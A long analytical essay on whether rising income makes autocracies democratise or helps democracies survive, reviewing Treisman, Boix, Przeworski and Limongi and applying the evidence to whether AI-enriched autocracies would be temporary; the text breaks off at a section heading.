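# Do Wealthy Countries Stay Democratic? Income, the Durability of Autocracy, and Long-Run AI Governance

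## The question, the measures and the argument in outline

Rich countries are mostly democracies. Poor countries are far less reliably so, and political scientists have argued about the reason since 1959, when the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset proposed that economic development favours democratic government. The pattern is starkest at the top of the income scale. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, set income against political regime for 2016 and found only three kinds of country above about $25,000 per head in 2011 dollars: developed democracies, a handful of dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. No other kind of country had ever been that rich. China, which people often bring up as the exception, was still under $15,000 in 2016, and autocracy is quite common at that level. (An autocracy here is a state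 whose rulers do not owe their office to competitive elections with a broad franchise.)

The link between income and democracy is also old. Between 1850 and 1972, Treisman's correlations between countries' incomes and their democracy scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight line. After 1973 the correlation fluctuated, and in some years it disappeared, because several oil exporters had become very rich under autocratic rulers. Excluding countries that produce more than $2,000 worth of oil and gas per head restores the correlation to between 0.40 and 0.68.

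A correlation like this raises four separate questions, and it is easy to answer one of them with evidence about another:

1. Does a higher income make autocracies democratise?
2. Does a higher income keep democracies from breaking down, that is, from turning into autocracies?
3. How fast does either thing happen?
4. Does income itself do the work, or does something that usually accompanies it, such as schooling, industry or a particular history?

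Income might protect existing democracies without creating new ones, or it might create them so slowly that nobody now living under an autocracy would benefit much. And if schooling rather than income explains the link with democracy, we should not expect the usual result in a country that gets rich without educating its people.

### Measuring democracy

None of these questions has an answer until somebody decides which countries count as democracies. Three approaches turn up constantly in the research.

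Polity, a project of the Center for Systemic Peace, scores each country from −10 to +10. Its researchers read academic literature and news reports, then add up points for how competitively a country picks its chief executive, how tightly other institutions constrain that person, and how open political competition is. A country that scores +6 or more usually counts as a democracy.

Other researchers prefer a yes-or-no test of elections. The political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning does all the original coding for the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which includes a test of whether elections are competitive. According to Our World in Data's *Competitive elections* (2026), a country passes if the opposition could take power by winning enough votes. That requires elections on schedule, little systematic coercion of voters, and no fraud large enough to decide the winner. Biased media, lopsided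 campaign money and a tilted playing field do not affect the coding. Carles Boix and colleagues use a similar test but also require that at least half of adult men have the vote, a threshold low enough for many nineteenth-century states to meet.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, takes a third route. It puts detailed questions to thousands of country experts and combines their answers in a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain the result is. From these data come four regime types, which Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* sets out:

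- In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose the chief executive or the legislature in multi-party elections.
- An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but without the freedoms that would make them free and fair.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair ones.
- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law.

A small change in score can move a country between the two middle types. At one point V-Dem's data put Zambia at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 1994 to 2004, and just above the 0.5 cut-off for 2005 to 2007. Zambia was therefore classed as having democratised with almost no change in its institutions. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but gives a range of 74 to 95 democracies after allowing for measurement error.

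The United States in 2025 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026) compares V-Dem's rating with those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Freedom House scores political rights and civil liberties, while the Economist Intelligence Unit uses a broader idea of democracy that includes political culture. The table adds Polity's score.

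| Measure | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | Free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy |
| Polity | −10 to +10 | in transition | 0 | No longer a democracy |

V-Dem and Polity largely agree on the facts about the United States. The Center for Systemic Peace still codes American elections as competitive. It lowered the country's score chiefly by applying a code of "unlimited executive authority" from January 2025, after a Supreme Court ruling had given presidents broad legal immunity. Nord and colleagues likewise report that legislative constraints on the president weakened by a third in a single year while elections stayed sound. But Polity uses constraints on the executive to help decide whether a country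 is a democracy at all, while V-Dem uses them only to decide whether a democracy is a liberal one.

Treisman runs his tests with five alternative thresholds. Under two of them, Polity's +6 and V-Dem's "liberal democracy", the United States would count as having a democratic breakdown in 2025. The other three are based on elections and the right to vote, and they show no obvious sign of a breakdown. Polity's result needs some caution because the project lost its government funding in 2020 and its regular data stop at 2018. It scored the United States at +5 for 2020, +8 for 2021 and 0 from January 2025. A study that used those scores would find three regime changes in about five years, although most people would say the country had at most one.

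Hungary raises the same difficulty in reverse. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. But in April 2026 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán conceded defeat in an election in which the opposition had won 138 of 199 seats with 99% of the votes counted (Axios, *Earthquake in Hungary*, 2026). That vote may turn out to have begun a democratisation if Hungary was an autocracy, but it was an ordinary change of government if the only test is whether the opposition could win.

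*Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, a comparison of the main measures, argues that they are "not interchangeable", and these two cases bear that out. But the measures agree on the extremes. All seven approaches compared in Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) readily separate Norway and Chile from North Korea and Saudi Arabia. Most of the rich autocracies in Treisman's count are also far from the line between democracy and autocracy: V-Dem classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy and Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as closed ones. So the choice of measure probably matters less for how long rich autocracies last than for whether rich democracies are breaking down, because a democracy can decline a long way (political scientists call this backsliding) before all the measures agree that it has ended.

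### Income per head and base years

Income per head means GDP per person, adjusted for prices. A dollar bought more in 1985 than it does now, and it buys more haircuts in Jakarta than in Zurich, so researchers convert every figure into the dollars of one base year. Treisman mostly uses the Maddison Project's historical estimates, in 2011 dollars.

An income threshold means little without its base year, and readers are often confused because studies use different ones. If prices doubled between an earlier base year and 2011, for example, a threshold of $6,000 in the older dollars would be the same as one of $12,000 in 2011 dollars, but a reader comparing the two numbers would think the studies disagreed.

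Argentina illustrates the 2011 scale. By Treisman's account, it had only autocratic governments until 1912, when income was just under $7,000. It then alternated between autocracy and some form of competitive democracy for seven decades. It has stayed democratic since 1983, when income was nearing $13,000, and income has since risen to around $19,000. This looks more like a range of incomes in which either regime can survive than a single threshold that a country crosses once.

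Treisman also calls income "at best an imperfect proxy" for development. GDP counts oil and factory output in the same way, although an oil well needs far fewer trained workers than a factory.

### Transition rates and half-lives

A transition rate is the probability per year that a regime of one type changes into the other. The estimate is the number of transitions divided by the number of years in which one could have happened. For example, four democratisations in a combined 80 years of autocracy across several countries give an estimated rate of 5% a year.

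Such a rate is easier to grasp as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of regimes to disappear. Start with 100 autocracies and a rate of 5%. After one year 95 remain, after two years about 90, and after *t* years 100 × 0.95^*t*. Year 13 leaves 51 and year 14 leaves 49, so the half-life is about 14 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation.)

| Transition rate per year | Half-life | Left out of 100 after 50 years |
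|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 61 |
| 2% | 35 years | 36 |
| 5% | 14 years | 8 |
| 10% | 7 years | fewer than 1 |

Small differences in the rate therefore lead to large differences in how many regimes survive for generations. This is a problem because rich autocracies without oil are so rare that one more or one fewer transition changes the estimated rate considerably. In the example above, a fifth democratisation would raise the rate from 5% to more than 6%.

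The table is also based on a constant rate, but the rate may fall as a regime ages. Treisman finds that development prompts democratisation mostly in a new leader's early years, and that leaders who get through those years become entrenched. If the rate does fall, more autocracies reach 50 years than the table implies.

If autocracies become democracies at one steady rate and democracies break down at another, the share of countries that are democracies eventually settles at the first rate divided by the sum of the two. In an invented example, autocracies democratise at 2% a year regardless of income, while democracies break down at 8% a year in poor countries and 0.2% in rich ones. In the long run, 20% of poor countries and 91% of rich ones will be democracies. This looks just like the real-world pattern, even though getting richer does nothing to end an autocracy in the example. To separate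 the first of the four questions from the second, researchers therefore have to observe the transitions themselves, not just which countries are rich and which are democratic at one point in time.

### Comparing a country with itself

The fourth question, whether income itself is the cause, needs another method. Countries differ in many ways that might affect both their wealth and their politics, such as geography, religion, and who colonised them and how. Country fixed effects are a statistical method that removes the differences that never change, by comparing each country only with itself at other times. The test is whether a country was more democratic in the years when it was richer than its own average.

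*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) centred the dispute on whether income brings democracy or a country's history produces both. It compares Colombia with the United States, which is richer and more democratic. The two countries have very different histories, which may explain the differences in both wealth and politics, so the comparison alone can't show that income brings democracy.

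A hypothetical example shows what the method does. Over forty years, country A's income rises from $30,000 to $50,000 while its democracy score stays at 9 out of 10. Country B's income rises from $8,000 to $12,000 while its score stays at 3. Income and democracy are associated across the two countries, because the richer one is more democratic. But comparing each country with its own past shows no association, because both got richer and neither score changed. Acemoglu and colleagues report something similar in real data, where the association between income and democracy disappears once they add country fixed effects.

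The method removes only the influence of factors that stay constant, so a war or a religious revival can still bias the result. Researchers often add year fixed effects, which remove shocks that hit every country at once. A country like A also provides little evidence, because its score had almost no room to rise however rich it became. And a comparison over one year may miss an effect that takes twenty years to appear.

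### The argument about AI

This bears on AI governance, the field concerned with how governments, companies and laws should steer advanced AI. One fear in the field is that AI could help autocrats take or keep power. How much that matters in the long run depends heavily on how long such a regime would last. A bad government that falls after forty years does terrible harm, but later generations can recover from much of it. Lock-in would be worse, because a regime or a set of values would become so secure that it lasts indefinitely.

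The evidence on income and democracy suggests a reason to worry less about autocracy in particular. The discounting argument, as it will be called here, has three steps:

1. Advanced AI will make countries very wealthy, autocracies included.
2. Wealthy countries do not stay autocratic for long. On the historical record they become democracies within decades, and then remain democracies.
3. An autocracy in a world with advanced AI would therefore probably be temporary, so autocracy deserves less weight among the long-run risks of AI than it would if it were likely to last.

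The second step requires that rich autocracies democratise, that they do so within decades, and that the resulting democracies survive. These requirements correspond to the first three of the four questions. The answer to the fourth determines whether the first two steps can be combined. If income itself ends autocracies, wealth from AI should have the same effect as any other wealth. If the cause is something else that has so far accompanied income, the argument also requires that it accompany wealth from AI.

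## The view that development brings democracy, after a delay

Lipset argued in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) that the richer a nation is, "the greater the chances that it will sustain democracy". *Revisions to Lipset's Economic Theory of Democratic Development* (Banerjee, 2012) lists industry and education alongside national wealth among the things Lipset thought democracy needed. Because Lipset's claim was about odds, a few exceptions can't refute it. As Treisman notes, we should expect some poor democracies, such as India, and some rich autocracies.

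Read literally, Lipset's sentence is only about countries staying democratic. Modernisation theory also claims that development helps turn autocracies into democracies, and the discounting argument depends on that further claim.

Several early cases counted against the theory. Germany and Japan industrialised without becoming stable democracies, Soviet scientists sent probes into space under communist rule, and in the 1970s military juntas took over the most advanced economies in Latin America. Treisman answers that none of these regimes lasted. That is true, but Germany and Japan became democracies under foreign occupation after losing a world war, so it is hard to know how much their incomes contributed. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay are better evidence because they democratised without foreign occupation.

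### Data from before 1950

For a while, the statistical evidence also seemed to contradict the theory. Influential work in the 1990s, using data from 1950 to 1990, found that wealth sustained democracies but did little to create them. Boix and Stokes (2003) argued in *Endogenous Democratization* that this period was misleading to study.

One problem was that hardly any rich autocracies were left to observe. The data included 679 country-years (one country in one year) with incomes above $7,000 per head in 1985 dollars, and only 35 of them were autocracies. We should expect this if development turns autocracies into democracies, because most of the transitions would happen before countries became rich. Boix and Stokes imagine a world in 2050 with a single dictatorship left, at an income of $10,000. The estimated probability of a dictatorship falling at that income would be 1 if it fell and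 0 if it survived, and neither estimate would be reliable because it would rest on a single case.

The start date was also a problem, because much of Western Europe had democratised before 1950. Boix and Stokes went back to the mid-nineteenth century and found that income had a large effect on democratisation. Between then and the Second World War, they report, this effect was stronger than the effect of income on the survival of democracies. They also calculated that some countries that had developed under dictatorship should democratise within as few as three years of reaching an income of $12,000. That figure is a statistical model's prediction for some countries, and the model was based on very few autocracies at that income, so it supports the discounting argument less than it seems to.

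Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, used data going back to 1820 and included the country and year fixed effects that had made the association between income and democracy vanish in Acemoglu and colleagues' data. He estimated the relationship between a country's income and its democracy score ten years later, controlling for its current score. He used Polity scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of income was 0.124. Because 0.374 of each score carries over to the next decade, the effect of a lasting rise in income builds up over time to 0.124 / (1 − 0.374), or about 0.2.

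This 0.2 is the effect of a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a country's income, which means multiplying income by about 2.7. Boix describes it as the effect of doubling income, but doubling gives about 0.14, or nearly three points on Polity's original scale.

Boix tried to rule out the possibility that democracy makes countries rich rather than the other way round. He used four instruments, which are sources of variation in income that should affect democracy only through income. One was the income of a country's trading partners. Another was the genetic distance between populations, because technology should spread more slowly between genetically distant ones. The other two projected each country's relative income in 1850 forward along a growth trend. The results were as large as before or larger, except that the trade instrument stopped working once he added year effects.

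The 1850 instruments are only partly reassuring. If the rich countries of 1850 had something else in common, such as their institutions, that took a century to affect their politics, the estimated effect of income would include the effect of that shared factor. The rival view is that income and democracy share older causes of this kind.

Boix also estimates that above about $10,000 in 1996 dollars, extra income no longer raised the chance of democratisation, although it continued to make democracies more secure. He thinks this is because the few autocracies left at that level are unusual, such as oil states. He may well be right, but that leaves the discounting argument with little direct evidence about the cases that matter most to it, autocracies that become far richer than $10,000.

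The effect of income also varied with world politics. Boix found no effect before 1850, when the conservative monarchies of the Holy Alliance were crushing liberal revolts across Europe. He found a clear effect from 1850 to 1920, none between the wars or at the height of the Cold War, and the largest from the late 1970s. He argues that great powers prop up friendly regimes abroad and undermine hostile ones. He estimated the coefficient on income at 0.17 when every great power was a democracy, 0.10 when the world was split between rival blocs, and slightly below zero under the Holy Alliance. So a historical rate of democratisation partly reflects who was powerful at the time, and need not hold in a century with a different balance of power.

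### An effect that takes ten to twenty years

Treisman's main contribution is about timing. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2014), he used the same kind of regression as Acemoglu and colleagues but varied the gap between readings, using 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. For all countries between 1960 and 2000, he found no clear effect of income on democracy at any gap, as they had. He then extended the data to 1820–2008 and kept only countries that were not yet democracies. One-year and five-year gaps still showed no clear effect, but the long-run effect was 0.18 at ten years and 0.25 at twenty. On the twenty-year estimate, an autocracy with $20,000 per head (in 1990 dollars) ends up 0.58 higher on the 0-to-1 democracy scale than one with $2,000.

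Part of the reason is that political institutions rarely change from one year to the next, so the best predictor of a country's democracy score next year is its score this year. Over twenty years, the current score is almost useless as a predictor, and income is much more informative.

In the 2020 review Treisman turned from scores to transitions, using this equation:

*d*ᵢₜ = *b* · *y*ᵢₜ₋₁ + γᵢ + φₜ + εᵢₜ

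Here *d* is 1 if country *i* is a democracy at reading *t* and 0 otherwise. *y* is the base-10 logarithm of its income per head at the previous reading. γ and φ are the country and year fixed effects, and ε is the part the other terms don't explain. Treisman ran the regression separately on countries that had been autocracies at the previous reading and on those that had been democracies. For autocracies, *b* is the increase in the chance of having democratised associated with ten times the income. For democracies, it is the increase in the chance of still being one.

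The table gives *b* for each of the five thresholds, with standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, an estimate less than two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

| Threshold for democracy | Democratising, 1 year | Democratising, 20 years | Observations, 20 years | Staying democratic, 20 years | Observations, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity score of +6 or more | 0.003 (0.012) | 0.50 (0.19) | 327 | 1.42 (0.37) | 123 |
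| Competitive elections | 0.015 (0.015) | 0.69 (0.20) | 307 | 1.28 (0.43) | 146 |
| Competitive elections, at least half of men can vote | 0.008 (0.014) | 0.55 (0.24) | 324 | 1.41 (0.49) | 147 |
| Competitive elections, all men can vote | 0.001 (0.014) | 0.55 (0.19) | 343 | 1.03 (0.47) | 110 |
| V-Dem liberal democracy | 0.014 (0.008) | 0.23 (0.13) | 375 | 1.01 (0.53) | 57 |

The figure of 0.69 is the difference between a rich autocracy's chance of democratising within twenty years and a poor one's, not the rich autocracy's chance itself. If an autocracy with $1,000 per head had a 10% chance, a figure invented for illustration, one with $10,000 would have a chance of 60% to 79% under the first four thresholds and 33% for liberal democracy. These chances correspond to half-lives of roughly 9 to 15 years for the first four and 35 years for liberal democracy. The regression does not supply the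 starting figure, and a different one would give different half-lives.

A tenfold increase in income is also a very big change, one that takes a country growing at 3% a year 78 years. Doubling income is associated with an increase of 15 to 21 percentage points in the chance of democratising over twenty years, or 7 points for liberal democracy.

Some of the large gap between the 1-year and 20-year columns arises because the longer period adds up twenty yearly chances. For competitive elections, 20 × 0.015 is 0.30, well short of the 0.69 in the table, so the longer period doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. For liberal democracy, 20 × 0.014 is 0.28, which is already more than the 0.23 in the table. This is only a rough check because the yearly estimates are imprecise. Still, the evidence for a delayed effect comes from the first four thresholds, not from liberal democracy.

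All five survival estimates are above 1, although no probability can rise by more than 1. The regression fits a straight line, which isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Treisman calculates that, on the Polity measure, a democracy's chance of lasting another twenty years rises from around zero at $2,000 to certainty at $10,000. At $20,000, the same line gives a chance of about 140%. The estimates are good evidence that income and survival are related, but poor evidence of how strong the relationship is.

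One reason to use a straight line anyway is that the usual alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, a logit model with country fixed effects, drops every country whose regime never changed. Treisman (2012) points out in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* that this would exclude all the autocracies that became rich and stayed autocratic, and so exaggerate the effect of income.

The samples are also small, with 57 to 375 observations for the 20-year gap, and the regression must estimate an effect for every country and every period. Both 20-year estimates for liberal democracy are within two standard errors of zero. The result for survival is also weaker than Treisman's summary implies. He describes a strong relationship over 10 to 20 years, but at ten years only the Polity estimate is clearly above zero, and the other four range from −0.11 to 0.17.

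The best-supported result is that, over twenty years, richer autocracies were much more likely than poorer ones to start holding elections that the opposition could win. The evidence that they went on to become liberal democracies is weaker.

### Why the ruler usually has to go first

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in 1975. Under his rule, income per head quadrupled and the country became the world's eleventh-largest industrial economy, but the regime stayed brutal throughout. Within a few years of his death, Spain had one of the highest democracy scores in the world.

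Treisman thinks this is the normal pattern and explains the delay. In his view, development prepares a country for democracy, but little happens until the ruler leaves. He tested this with Archigos, a dataset of who actually held power in each independent state between 1875 and 2004 and how each leader left office. With gaps of 5 to 20 years, the long-run effect of income was between 0.12 and 0.22 where the leader had recently changed, and indistinguishable from zero where the leader had stayed.

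Democratisation removes rulers, which could explain why leaders leaving and democratisation go together. Treisman therefore looked at 100 cases in which an autocrat died of natural causes in office, since the timing of such a death usually has nothing to do with politics. In the ten years after the death, democracy scores rose by 0.19 more in countries with incomes of $10,000 per head than in countries with $1,000. In decades when no leader left office, income made no difference.

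That comparison slightly overstates the support for the theory. Rulers who introduce free elections often lose them, and a decade in which that happens counts as one with a change of leader. The group with no change therefore excludes many democratisations by construction. A fairer comparison is with decades in which no leader died naturally but some left in other ways, where the effect was 0.10. The difference between 0.19 and 0.10 is in the direction the theory predicts, but it could be chance, since the larger figure has a standard error of 0.07.

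Treisman also tested shocks from outside the country. The political scientist Ryan Kennedy had argued that economic crises set off regime change, after which richer autocracies become democracies and poorer ones become new autocracies. Treisman found this pattern only where the crisis brought down the leader. After global recessions, a tenfold higher income was associated with a rise of 0.33 in the democracy score where the leader left and 0.07 where the leader survived. After military defeats, excluding wars that led to foreign occupation, the figures were 1.18 and −0.02. But these estimates rest on only 14 defeats in which the leader left and 13 in which the leader stayed, and 1.18 is larger than the full range of the democracy scale.

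Treisman also lists the 21 autocrats between 1875 and 2004 under whom income rose above $6,000 in 1990 dollars. On average, their countries became slightly less democratic while they ruled. In the decade after they left, 16 of the 21 countries moved towards democracy, and Polity scores rose by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 for autocracies in general.

This is impressive, although the cases are less independent than they look. Four of the 16 are the Soviet Union, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which all became more democratic when Soviet communism collapsed. Another is Germany after Hitler. Some of the changes were also small. Syria counts among the 16 because its score rose by two points after Hafez al-Assad died.

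Treisman attributes the effect of a new ruler mainly to selection. In a developed autocracy, new rulers who are willing to reform tend either to democratise or to lose power quickly. After a decade or two, the rulers still in office are mostly those who never wanted reform. Autocrats who went on to serve 17 years did not respond to their country's income even in their first year. The share with a college degree falls from 58% among autocrats in their first year to 36% among those in their thirtieth. In a country with $10,000 per head, college-educated autocrats liberalised considerably more than others, while at $1,000 education made no difference.

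Autocrats also seem to become less active the longer they stay in office. With each extra year, the odds that an autocrat will move the country towards democracy fall by about 5%, the odds of a move towards harsher rule by about 11%, and the odds of a major change to the constitution by about 10%. New autocrats start more military disputes than long-serving ones. Rulers may grow cautious over time, or the factional struggles that follow a succession may die down. Treisman calls this part of the evidence "hardly definitive".

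If he is right, how long a rich autocracy lasts depends heavily on how long its rulers stay in power. A country could get rich early in one ruler's forty-year reign and stay autocratic for decades without contradicting the theory.

### High income and fast growth

Treisman finds that high income and fast growth have opposite effects on democratisation, even though growth is what produces a high income. A high income makes democratisation more likely once the ruler leaves, but fast growth makes the ruler less likely to leave, because it pleases the public and raises government revenue. The effect of growth held when he used growth in a country's trading partners as an instrument, which makes it harder to argue that the link exists only because secure rulers produce better growth.

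Autocrats therefore face a dilemma, because growth helps them stay in power but gradually creates a society that is harder to hand over to a son or a trusted colleague. Many choose growth anyway. In the 2012 draft, Treisman used Hegel's phrase "the cunning of reason" to describe how rulers who care only about their own survival end up preparing their country for democracy.

Because of the delay, an autocracy in the middle of a boom can be very secure in the short run, but this is weak evidence of what will happen to the regime after a succession at a higher level of income. Observers who see that security and conclude that modernisation theory has failed are judging it too early.

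### One income, two possible regimes

In the 2020 review, Treisman combined these findings with those of Kennedy and others into what he calls conditional modernisation theory. According to this theory, development prepares a country for democracy, and a disruptive event triggers the transition. The event might be an economic crisis, a military defeat or a death in office, though he finds that such events matter mostly because they change the leader.

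The theory relies on the idea of an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by acting differently if everybody else carries on as before. Autocracy can be an equilibrium. Most citizens may want the ruler gone, but protesting is dangerous, so each will protest only if they expect many others to. Army officers and officials make a similar calculation about defecting. The regime is safe as long as everybody expects everybody else to stay quiet.

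In Treisman's model, autocracy is the only equilibrium in very poor countries, and democracy is the only one in very rich countries. At incomes in between, either regime can sustain itself, and which one a country has depends on what people expect of each other. A shock can change those expectations, so the country may switch from one regime to the other. In a country too poor to sustain democracy, the same shock just replaces one autocrat with another.

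Indonesia under Suharto is a good example. Income per head tripled during his rule and passed $6,000 in 2011 dollars. Growth made him look secure, and as late as 1996 specialists were writing that he was increasing his control. Then the Asian financial crisis hit the economy, protesters filled the streets, and Suharto resigned in 1998.

None of this made democracy inevitable. Suharto's vice-president, B. J. Habibie, succeeded him, and in a poorer country political change might well have stopped there. But the opposition wanted Habibie out as well. As Treisman recounts, he relaxed controls on the press, legalised opposition parties and promised elections for the following year. The opposition then stopped demanding his resignation and began preparing its campaigns.

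Indonesia's transition fits every part of the theory. Years of development were followed by a sudden stop to growth, the departure of the leader, and a new ruler who had more to gain from elections than from resisting them. This supports the theory's account of how transitions start. But Indonesia's income of $6,000 was in the middle range, where either regime can survive, so we can't learn from this case whether autocracy becomes impossible at $60,000.

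The theory also helps explain why democracy spreads in waves. Treisman calculates that almost three quarters of the net increase in democracies since 1820 came in four bursts: 1917–21, 1944–50, 1988–95 and 1999–2007. World wars and global slumps can bring down many autocrats at once, and the richer autocracies among them then tend to become democracies. In his data, leader turnover and the effect of income both peaked during the first two great waves of democratisation. The theory fits the third wave, which began in the 1970s, less well, because leader turnover rose less and poor countries such as Haiti and Pakistan democratised alongside richer ones such as Hungary and South Korea.

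The theory is hard to test because it is so flexible. A rich autocracy's survival can be explained by saying that the right shock has not come yet or, if the autocracy has already survived a change of leader, that it is still in the middle range. Treisman allows that oil money or an undemocratic culture can keep autocracy viable even at high incomes, and he calls Singapore, which changed leaders in 1990 without liberalising, an anomaly that is "harder to rationalize". He also says that the theory still needs to become precise enough to generate new predictions. Until somebody specifies where the middle range ends, it is hard to say how many surviving rich autocracies would count against the theory.

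The shocks are often the ruler's own fault. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined whether those in power had chosen each democratisation since 1800. Theories in which rulers deliberately share power, for example to head off a revolution, fit up to about a third of the cases. In more than two thirds, the rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that helped to bring it about. Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina, for example, started and lost a war over the Falkland Islands. In Bangladesh, as BloombergQuint's *History is filled with self destructing dictators* recounts, police shot an opposition activist at a rally, and the uprising that followed forced President Hussain Muhammad Ershad to resign. The Soviet Politburo picked Mikhail Gorbachev to preserve its power.

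Hindsight may inflate the count. When a ruler falls while trying to hold on, observers can usually find a decision that looks like a blunder, and rulers who made similar decisions and survived don't appear in a list of democratisations. But even if mistakes contributed to a much smaller share of democratisations, they would still affect the speed of change. Development makes a ruler's mistakes more likely to end in democracy, but it doesn't determine how often rulers make them. A regime that chose its leaders carefully, avoided wars it might lose and kept its police under control could last much longer than the average rich autocracy has.

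## The view that wealth protects democracy but does not create it

Two political scientists, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, did most of the 1990s research that Boix and Stokes criticised. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) gave two possible reasons why most rich countries are democracies. Development might turn autocracies into democracies, which they called the "endogenous" explanation. Or democracies might arise for reasons that have little to do with income and then last longer in rich countries, which they called the "exogenous" explanation.

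They favoured the exogenous explanation, in which autocracies fall at every level of income because of lost wars, economic crises, foreign pressure or the death of a dictator such as Franco. The new democracy will probably soon collapse in a poor country but survives in a rich one, so rich democracies accumulate over the decades.

This mattered for foreign policy. Around 1960, many scholars thought that poor countries needed a dictatorship to develop, and that development would then bring democracy. *Democracy and Development* (Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues, 2000), the book that extended the 1997 article, recounts how this reasoning helped to justify support for anti-communist dictatorships, and rejects both claims. An earlier article from the same project, *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), found that of 98 countries that started out as dictatorships with incomes below $2,000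 per head, only four had reached $5,000 by the end of the data.

### How long regimes lasted at each income

The 1997 article covers 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, with 101 spells of democracy and 123 of autocracy. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. They counted a country as a democracy if it filled both the chief executive's office and the legislature through elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. In doubtful cases they required the ruling party to have lost an election, so they counted a country as an autocracy if its ruling party had won every election for more than two terms.

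They then counted how often each type of regime gave way to the other in each income band. The expected life in the table is an average, equal to one divided by the yearly transition rate. The half-life is about 70% as long. Incomes are in 1985 dollars.

| Income per head | Breakdowns of democracy | Expected life of a democracy | Democratisations | Expected life of an autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
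| Up to $1,000 | 9 in 72 years | 8 years | 6 in 915 years | 153 years |
| $1,001–2,000 | 14 in 245 | 18 | 18 in 727 | 40 |
| $2,001–3,000 | 7 in 184 | 26 | 8 in 290 | 36 |
| $3,001–4,000 | 5 in 150 | 30 | 3 in 186 | 62 |
| $4,001–5,000 | 2 in 107 | 54 | 6 in 122 | 20 |
| $5,001–6,000 | 1 in 113 | 113 | 5 in 78 | 16 |
| $6,001–7,000 | 1 in 121 | 121 | 2 in 32 | 16 |
| Above $7,000 | 0 in 619 | no breakdowns | 1 in 30 | 30 |

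The richest democracy to break down was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 in 1975, the year before the military took power. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, and none fell. Przeworski and Limongi say that no democracy above that level fell before 1950 either, although they had to guess at the older incomes. They put Germany at $1,474 when its democracy ended in 1933, and Italy at $1,814 in 1922.

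People sometimes get the base year of this threshold wrong. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, treats $6,055 as 1975 dollars rather than 1985 dollars and updates it to $35,966 for 2025. American consumer prices doubled between 1975 and 1985, so the correct figure is about $18,000. The mistake matters because a democracy that broke down at $25,000 in 2025 dollars would contradict the original claim but not Kaufman's version of it. In the 2011 dollars that Treisman uses, the threshold is roughly $13,000.

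Rich democracies were also much more likely to survive stagnant or falling incomes. Democracies with incomes under $2,000 broke down in 12 of the 107 years that followed a year of stagnation or decline. Przeworski and Limongi write that rich democracies went through 252 such years without a breakdown. However, their tally by growth rate lists only 136 such years above $6,000, including Argentina's breakdown, so the smaller number is safer to use. It still implies a risk of less than 1% a year, compared with 11% in the poor democracies.

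### Why wealth might protect democracy

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less reason to fight over the state. A party that loses an election still gets some of the country's income. It could take everything if it fought and won, but extra income adds less to people's satisfaction when they already have a lot. War also destroys factories and roads, and rich countries take longer to recover.

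Suppose a party's supporters in a poor country can live on $1,000 each under democracy, or seize the state and live on $2,000. In a rich country, the choice is between $20,000 and $40,000. Let satisfaction be −1/*c*, where *c* is income in thousands of dollars. Seizing the state then adds 0.5 to satisfaction in the poor country (from −1 to −0.5) but only 0.025 in the rich one (from −0.05 to −0.025). If the risk of death or prison lowers satisfaction by 0.1, fighting is worthwhile only in the poor country.

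The result depends on how quickly satisfaction levels off as income rises. If satisfaction followed the logarithm of income, doubling income would add the same amount of satisfaction at every income level, and rich and poor parties would be equally tempted to fight. Fighting must also do some harm besides destroying a fixed share of income, because the harm from losing a fixed share would shrink along with the gain from winning. These assumptions are plausible, but without them, the fact that people have more to lose isn't enough to produce the result.

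A more serious problem is that the same reasoning seems to apply to autocrats. An autocrat in a rich country also gains little from keeping everything rather than a share, and has a lot to lose in a fight. When Boix and Stokes put this reasoning into a formal model, growth made democracies more stable and autocrats more willing to hold elections. So Przeworski and Limongi need to explain why autocrats are different. One possibility is that a party that loses an election can compete in the next one, whereas an autocrat who steps down may face prison or exile however rich the country is.

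Another explanation for the pattern is that rich countries have better-educated citizens, who may value democracy more. Przeworski and Limongi tested this using the average years of schooling in the labour force. Schooling helped democracies survive, but income still had an effect after they controlled for schooling, and its effect was much stronger than that of schooling.

### What zero breakdowns can prove

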